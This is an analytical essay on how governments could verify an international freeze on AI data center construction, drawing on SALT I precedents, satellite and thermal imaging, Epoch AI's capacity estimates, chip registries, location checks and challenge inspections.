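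The health department said xAI did not need a permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). Officials cited an exemption that let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days. Fortune (2025) reported that Anderson said no such exemption existed for turbines, and that the 364 days had passed anyway.

The figure of 15 comes from a separate application for permanent turbines, which the county approved on 2 July 2025, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The Memphis Flyer reported that the department told the law center the temporary turbines were not relevant to that application. xAI had no turbine permit when the 35 turbines were photographed from the airplane, so it could not have exceeded a permitted number. It either lacked a permit it needed or did not need one.

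The NAACP (2025), a civil rights organization, and a local group appealed against the new permit. They argued that the exemption for "nonroad engines", such as construction equipment, does not cover turbines of this size. In December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal. The Tri-State Defender reported that at the hearing, xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the county's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised that they needed no permit. On 15 January 2026, the EPA issued a rule that Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes as restating the agency's long-standing policy that such turbines need permits. The NAACP and its allies took this as confirmation that there had never been a loophole.

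The law center probably had the better legal argument, at least after the EPA's ruling. But photographs of the equipment could not show whether the rules allowed it, which had also been true of the Soviet control silos.

The 12 turbines in October 2025 were within the permit's limit of 15. xAI said in December that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines, according to WREG, a Memphis television station.

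Counts of mobile equipment also go out of date quickly. Across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, xAI had parked more turbines to power its second Memphis data center. Groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33. State regulators then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 on satellite images from mid-May. The turbines are on trailers, so all three figures may have been right on different days.

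### Heat

Thermal images show whether a turbine is running, while daylight photographs show only that it is on the site. In Memphis, the mayor said only 15 of the turbines were in use, but thermal images published by The Guardian showed 33 giving off heat, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. In late January 2026, a Floodlight drone recorded 15 unpermitted turbines running at Southaven, out of 27 on the site. State regulators said the turbines were portable and exempt from permits.

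Thermal images can also show how hard a data center is working. SynMax, a company that tracks industrial sites, flew a thermal drone past Microsoft's first Fairwater facility on 20 August 2026, two months after Microsoft announced that the facility was fully operational. Only some sections of the coolers were warm, which SynMax interpreted as a partial or rising load. At Helios, a converted Bitcoin mine, drone images showed the first hall running on 31 July, while another industry database still listed a start date of 30 November. SynMax noted that its satellite monitoring had less to detect at Helios because the buildings and the power connection already existed.

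A government checking a rival might not be able to fly drones near its data centers. It would need a thermal satellite, and until recently the public ones were too coarse. Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 meters, and cloud often blocks them, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). On 30 March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu released the satellite's first images in May, including one of a Cuban refinery taken two days before the Cuban government announced the plant's first products (SatVu, *First light, real insight*, 2026).

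The satellite's images are already on sale, and UP42's catalog page *SatVu* shows one of a data center in Abilene. An earlier SatVu image showed where heat was escaping from a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine, the largest in the United States, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that the company can detect when a data center starts up. The claim is plausible for a large site with coolers on the roof, but it comes from the company selling the images.

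Under a construction freeze, thermal images would be most useful for monitoring buildings that already exist. A supposed warehouse that began giving off 100 MW of heat would need explaining, but heat alone would not prove that it held AI chips, because some factories also run hot.

### Sites nobody has announced

Ajman and Colossus were both known sites. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that satellite images work well for following construction at known sites but poorly for finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too generic. The method works best for data centers above roughly 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may occupy part of an ordinary commercial building, with none of the usual equipment visible.

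Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had been more skeptical in late 2024. They argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. In response, the study argues that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's work on coolers has since partly answered the objection about power, but the number and type of chips are still hard to determine.

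Epoch usually starts with a tip. For example, it learned from The New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Its researchers knew that some of the sites were in Madison County, so they looked there for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites near a Meta data center in Ohio. Searching one county can work, but someone would have to repeat the search almost everywhere to report that nothing new had appeared in a whole country, as American analysts did for Soviet missile complexes in 1968.

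When it launched its database in November 2025, Epoch AI argued that the huge chillers at large data centers are hard to hide. In its methodology, Epoch acknowledges an important exception, Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power.

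Software could make a national search affordable. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several automated methods of finding kilns on more than 1.3 million image tiles from South and Central Asia. Kilns have a characteristic layout that a program can learn, but data centers vary between companies and countries and are easily confused with other industrial buildings. Automated detection of data centers is still mostly conceptual, according to the federation's study. A program would not have to be perfect if it could narrow a national search to a few thousand buildings for people to check.

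*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors watching both data centers and AI chips, but relying more on the chips. It argues that secret data centers might be hard to detect, whereas AI chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor.

Epoch needs chip sales data to judge how much its database is missing. It estimated that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In September the figure had been 44 percent, across 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Epoch recently counted 99 sites with a combined facility capacity of 20,400 MW. It concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and omits many data centers under 100 MW, so the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden.

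Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Sites in China are harder to monitor. Epoch cites no permits for Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and relied instead on satellite images, its cooling model, company statements and information about chip supplies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 MW of IT power, rising to 351 MW in early 2028.

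That is half the IT power of Colossus 1. But Huawei's chips are less efficient, and Epoch estimates that Horinger has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, 29 percent of Colossus 1's 276,000. An observer who knew only Horinger's power would have considerably overestimated its computing capacity.

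## Upgraded, relocated and hidden data centers

A freeze on construction could fail even if satellites monitored every declared data center. Owners could install better chips in existing buildings, move chips between sites, or run undeclared data centers. The 1972 negotiators had an easier task, because a new missile takes years to develop, nobody can move a silo, and digging one leaves marks that satellites can photograph for months.

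### More computing from the same power

The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes the same trend as a doubling every two years. A data center with a fixed power supply can therefore do about 40 percent more computing each year if its owner keeps replacing the chips.

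At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as before, a 100 MW data center full of Nvidia H100s on the day a freeze begins holds about 71,000 of them. If the owner refits the whole building *n* years later with the most efficient chips then on sale, and the chips' share of the power stays the same, the site will have the computing power of about 71,000 × 1.4ⁿ H100s.

| Years after the freeze | Power | H100-equivalents | Growth |
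|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 71,000 | 1.0× |
| 1 | 100 MW | 100,000 | 1.4× |
| 2 | 100 MW | 140,000 | 2.0× |
| 3 | 100 MW | 196,000 | 2.7× |
| 4 | 100 MW | 274,000 | 3.8× |
| 5 | 100 MW | 384,000 | 5.4× |

After four years this site would have about as much computing power as Colossus 1, which uses more than three times as much electricity. Satellite images would show little apart from delivery trucks and perhaps some new cooling equipment. The owner could also get the whole 5.4-fold increase from a single refit in the fifth year instead of refitting the building every year.

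The real gain could be somewhat smaller, because the chips use only about 40 percent of an AI data center's power, according to Epoch AI, and the rest of the equipment may not improve as fast. It could also be somewhat larger, because an owner could cut the power used for cooling. If the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use fell from 1.4 to 1.2, the computers would get 17 percent more electricity from the same supply.

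Refitting a 100 MW building with H100s would cost about $2.2 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip. But companies that could no longer build new data centers would have money to spend on chips, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar rises about 49 percent a year. Because that is slightly faster than the rise in performance per watt, the cost of filling the building would fall by about 6 percent a year.

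A freeze would still slow the growth of computing considerably. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow 98-fold in five years, compared with 5.4-fold from efficiency alone. Shortages of power and money might well prevent a 98-fold increase anyway, but even half that rate of growth would far exceed what owners could achieve in existing buildings.

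Safety depends on what developers can do with the computing they have, and training methods have been improving about threefold a year. If training methods and computing per watt both kept improving at their current rates for five years, the same 100 MW could support the equivalent of about 1,300 times as much training as at the start (243 × 5.4). A freeze would probably slow both trends, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

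### Could a power cap replace the silo limit?

The closest equivalent to the 1972 limit on silo size is a cap on a data center's electrical power. It would stop an owner from adding substations and cooling towers to an old site, which could otherwise grow much larger without a new building. But it would still allow the whole increase shown in the table above, much as the silo limit allowed the SS-19.

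To hold computing capacity steady, negotiators would have to lower the cap as chips improved. A site that started at 100 MW would be allowed 71 MW after one year and 19 MW after five. Its owner would have to keep buying new chips to maintain that capacity, or shut down most of the site. The parties would also have to predict the rate of improvement or renegotiate the cap every year.

Even a fixed cap would be hard to check from above. Suppose a treaty let each data center exceed its declared power by 15 percent, the upper end of the range for silos. A site declared at 100 MW could then use up to 115 MW. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. If the errors are equally likely in both directions, an observer would see the following:

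- For a site using 100 MW, four estimates in five would fall between 71 and 140 MW.
- For a site using 115 MW, four in five would fall between 82 and 161 MW.

These ranges overlap so much that a single estimate could not distinguish the sites. A government that accepted a one-in-ten risk of wrongly accusing a site at the limit could make an accusation only if its estimate exceeded 161 MW. The site's true power would have to be about 225 MW, nearly twice the limit, for the estimate to have a 90 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. The government therefore could not use this method to enforce a rule allowing increases of 10 or 15 percent.

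Observers can do better by comparing a site with its past. If a building with 20 identical cooling units gets four more of them, its cooling capacity has risen by 20 percent, however much heat each unit can handle. But the new units might be spares, and a change of equipment can mislead, as it did at Colossus. New coolers would therefore justify questioning the other side, though they would be weak evidence of a violation.

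An electricity meter would be much more accurate, but a foreign government can't install one without permission. Inspectors would also have to meter any on-site generators, not just the grid connection. AI companies that couldn't get connected to the grid quickly have turned to generating power on site, usually from natural gas, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

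A cap on computing power itself would count upgrades. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Two of them limit operations per second, one to 10¹⁹ and the other to 10²⁰, which is about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s running low-precision operations. The 100 MW site would exceed both limits from the start.

Such a cap requires someone to know which chips are in the building and how many. It would also need a rule for repairs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, the 100 MW site would have about 34 failures a day. Not every failure requires a new chip, but the owner would need a steady supply of spares. Manufacturers eventually stop making old models, so the parties would have to decide how much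 better a replacement could be than the original.

### What a ban on moving would have to count

The draft clause on construction bars a country from closing one data center and building a replacement elsewhere, but it does not bar moving the chips. A company could truck all the servers from a data center in one region to one that already exists in another.

Moving computers from one data center to another may be harmless if both sites are declared and neither exceeds its power limit. But a freeze would still have to count the emptied building, because the owner could fill it again. SALT I counted empty silos for the same reason.

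Upgrades create a more serious problem because the old chips still work. If the owner of the 100 MW site replaced its 71,000 H100s and the old chips went to an undeclared site, the country would have both sets in use. Together, the H100s could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about four hours. The Soviet Union had to dismantle an old launcher for each extra submarine tube, and a data center agreement would need a similar rule for old chips.

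A ban on relocation would therefore have to cover several things that nobody needed to count in 1972:

- the chips at each site, by type
- chips in storage or on their way between sites
- chips that an owner has sold or exported
- chips that an owner says it has destroyed

The 1972 agreement could leave out stored missiles because a country needed a launcher to fire them, and launchers were large and few in number. Chips also need a place with power and cooling, but many ordinary buildings can power and cool small numbers of them.

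### Registries, seals and location checks

Several methods could help governments keep track of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each would take to prepare if governments seriously wanted it.

| Method | What it would show | Time needed from late 2024 | What the owner or host must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Under 1 year | Reporting of every sale and move |
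| Inspectors checking chips | Whether the registry is accurate | Under 1 year | Entry to the data center |
| Monitoring of gates and perimeter | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years | A permanent watch on the site |
| Seals and tamper-evident packaging | Whether someone has opened or altered the hardware | 1–5 years | Access to fit and check them |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Secure chips with an internet connection |

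A registry lists only what owners have reported, so inspectors would have to check it, but they could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 5 percent of the chips registered at a site are missing. If inspectors look for 60 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1 percent are missing, they need to look for about 300 to have the same chance.

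Small losses are much harder to find this way. Inspectors would have to check about 12,000 of a site's 71,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 16, the draft agreement's threshold, had disappeared. Monitoring the gates would be more practical and has a precedent in the 1991 START treaty, which provided for continuous monitoring at the entrances of some missile factories.

Seals reveal tampering with the hardware but do not prevent it. They are useful only if inspectors return to check them and the agreement provides a penalty for a broken seal.

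Remote location checks could reduce the need for visits. Servers in known places send a message to a chip and measure how long it takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message left, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometers away. The chip is actually closer than this limit, because network delays add to the reply time. Several servers can narrow down the area, but Scher and Thiergart rate the precision as relatively low. The method could probably show that a chip was in the right country, but not in the right building.

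The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, which a government with enough resources might extract. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 were secure enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, still held that view in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately, but location checks still need better protection against tampering.

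Rahman, who also works at MIRI, writes that current hardware has no location checks, and that owners can add them later only if the chips already have suitable firmware. Scher and Thiergart had suggested an alternative for old chips, which was to put each one in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor. They expected the design to take one or two years, and producing and fitting the cases to take another year. Someone would still have to find the old chips and get access to them.

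Finding hidden data centers could be the hardest part of monitoring a freeze. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough to fill 14 data centers the size of the 100 MW example, although nothing suggests that a single owner holds them all.

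New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Inspectors could count chips at the plants that make them and follow them to declared data centers. If they did this reliably, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

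China's own chipmaking is the main complication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Foreign governments can use customs records to count the chips that cross a border, but not those that a Chinese factory delivers to a Chinese customer. To count those, inspectors would need access to the factory.

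### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten propose the principle that any hardware capable of violating an agreement must be monitored. They conclude that governments could keep control of known and newly made chips even if the agreement covered quite small clusters. They expect the search for existing chips in hidden buildings to fail first, because smaller buildings look more ordinary and there are many more of them.

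By one estimate, the smallest data center that satellites can practically detect is about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size may occupy only about 20,000 square feet, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 200,000 square feet have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 kilowatts it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

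The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it rests mainly on one image classifier, written by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognizing a data center in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country without producing thousands of false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists put the useful range of satellite images at roughly 50 to 100 MW and above.

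Even larger data centers could go undetected if they were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart are also somewhat hopeful about finding sites with more than 50,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes underwater sites as comparatively unlikely but does not dismiss the risk.

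Electricity records offer a second way to search. A data center draws a large and nearly constant load, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, however. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. If the search included sites as small as 1 MW, it would also turn up hospitals, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. Sites that generate their own power might not appear in a utility's records.

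Still, satellite images and electricity records reveal different things, so using both helps. If each had a 50% chance of missing a site, independently of the other, both would miss it only 25% of the time. A government trying to hide a site would plan for both, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

People can reveal what instruments miss. American analysts did not recognize the Soviet grain stores until emigrants explained them, and an engineer who had worked at a hidden data center could expose it in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The paper considers these three the most ready to use because they need little new technology, and it treats satellite images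 as only a supplement.

Rahman expects whistleblowing to be highly effective against companies that hide data centers, but not against states. Rewards can persuade a company's employees to come forward. A US program for reporting financial crimes pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. But an engineer on a secret state project might stay silent for fear of prison, or because they believe in the project.

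A tip or a suspicious photograph proves little until someone inspects the site. In a challenge inspection, one country demands to visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman rates this as moderately effective against both companies and states, and cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces under New START, which allowed up to 18 a year. But those inspectors visited facilities that the two countries had listed, so their visits are a better precedent for checking declared data centers than for finding hidden ones.

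The table compares the main methods. "Consent" here means the agreement of the country under observation.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Finding sites above about 10 MW | Smaller sites look ordinary | No |
| Supply-chain records | Estimating how many chips are missing | They identify owners better than locations | For domestic factories and sales |
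| Intelligence work | Any size of site | Uncertain and hard to share as proof | No |
| Aircraft and drones | A closer look at a suspected building | They see only the outside | Yes, to enter its airspace |
| Electricity records | Finding large, steady loads | Many other users, and on-site generation | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | Sites with many staff | Loyalty and fear of punishment | Yes, for legal protection at home |
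| Challenge inspections | Settling a specific suspicion | Inspectors must know where to go | Yes |

These limits are tolerable for a freeze on data centers of 50 MW or more. Such a site would be at least five times as large as the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. It would also need construction crews, electrical equipment and tens of thousands of chips, any of which might attract attention. A government could probably expect to find most sites that violated the freeze, though with less confidence than American analysts had about Soviet missile complexes.

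But sites too small for the freeze to cover could still train a frontier model. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier language model takes around 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed could do that in about 116 days. The draft agreement's 16-chip limit would cover such sites, but satellites could not check compliance. Negotiators would have to choose between a threshold that observers could check and one low enough to prevent dangerous training.

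Better chips also make the choice harder each year. Satellites detect a data center by its size and cooling, which depend on how much power it uses rather than how much computing it does. If computing per watt improves by 40 percent a year, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 54,000 in five years and look much the same.

### Training spread over many sites

A rule about the size of each data center assumes that a developer needs one big site to train an advanced model, which is becoming less true. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a training run that uses 10,000 MW across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. The main danger is that a country could train larger models without building anything, by combining data centers that already existed when the freeze began. Hiding such a run is a smaller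 concern, because each site would be huge and easy to see.

Training a model across many small sites is harder because the computers have to exchange large amounts of data and ordinary internet connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models. The amount was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but the paper's author thought these projects were unlikely to catch up this decade. He considered the technical problems solvable and saw gathering enough chips as the main obstacle.

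Rahman concludes that a determined developer could train advanced models across many small sites at extra cost. That cost gives companies a good reason not to do so today, but an agreement that restricted large sites would give them a reason to accept it. Governments might also accept costs that companies would not.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, think people overstate the danger. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that even if the number of data centers grows, only a few companies own them, so a government can ask those companies what is happening. This is a good answer for a government regulating its own industry, but it is less reassuring if the government itself is secretly breaking an agreement, because it would presumably help its companies conceal the work.

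Dispersed training is harder to hide in some ways. A developer with hundreds of sites needs more chips, staff and purchases than one with a single site, and any of these could expose it. Rahman therefore favors chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections over attempts to monitor internet traffic. Scher and Thiergart cite dispersal as one reason to track chips rather than buildings. To cover dispersed training, a construction freeze could limit a country's total number of chips as well as its large sites, but satellites would then no longer be enough to check compliance.

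### How much can governments verify?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most hopeful assessment. They conclude that governments could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, but not rules on the computing done inside data centers. They expect those rules to be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install special monitoring equipment in data centers and build a shared facility, trusted by both sides, to analyze the results without revealing secrets.

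The study deliberately takes the pessimistic view that dispersed training will work almost as well as training at one site, that training methods may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Its conclusion therefore doesn't require computing to stay concentrated in a few giant buildings, but it does require governments to agree to let the equipment in, even at fairly small sites.

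Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect a government could get around the layers that rely on chips and monitoring devices, because much of the technology is unfinished or untested. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it applies less to the smallest clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten stress hidden data centers, arguing that if governments can't find them, monitoring under a treaty will cover only the computing that its members choose to reveal. This does not directly contradict the Oxford study, because equipment that works very well at a declared data center can be useless for finding an undeclared one. They also don't recommend putting most research effort into better searches, since progress may be easier on tracking new chips and monitoring known ones.

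Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence work can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but not the details of what its computers do. Because a freeze on large buildings concerns the broad shape, governments could begin monitoring it with the tools they have. They could use the time to develop tools for monitoring a limit on training, which concerns the details. The Interim Agreement was meant to last five years, and five years of development would take up the whole of a freeze that long, leaving no time for delays.

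### Consent to enter

SALT I never required a country to admit foreign inspectors. Under the same terms, countries could use satellites, intelligence work and trade records to monitor a data center freeze. They would need to admit inspectors to count chips, fit seals, read electricity meters, watch gates or search suspected buildings.

Governments would have reasons to refuse a challenge inspection. A data center may hold a leading company's trained models, which an inspector might try to steal, or it may be used for military work. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. A host could also suspect that the inspection was a pretext for spying.

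Inspectors checking a freeze would need to see much less than inspectors checking a limit on training. To confirm that a site had not grown, they could count the chips, record their types and read the meters without seeing any code or data. They would still learn how much computing power the host had, which a government might want to keep secret at a military site. The parties could exempt a few such sites, but each exempt site would be a place to put extra chips.

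The Soviet Union did not accept regular inspections of its missile bases until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, fifteen years after SALT I. According to MIRI, counting chips at declared data centers would take so little preparation that inspectors could start almost as soon as governments agreed to let them in.
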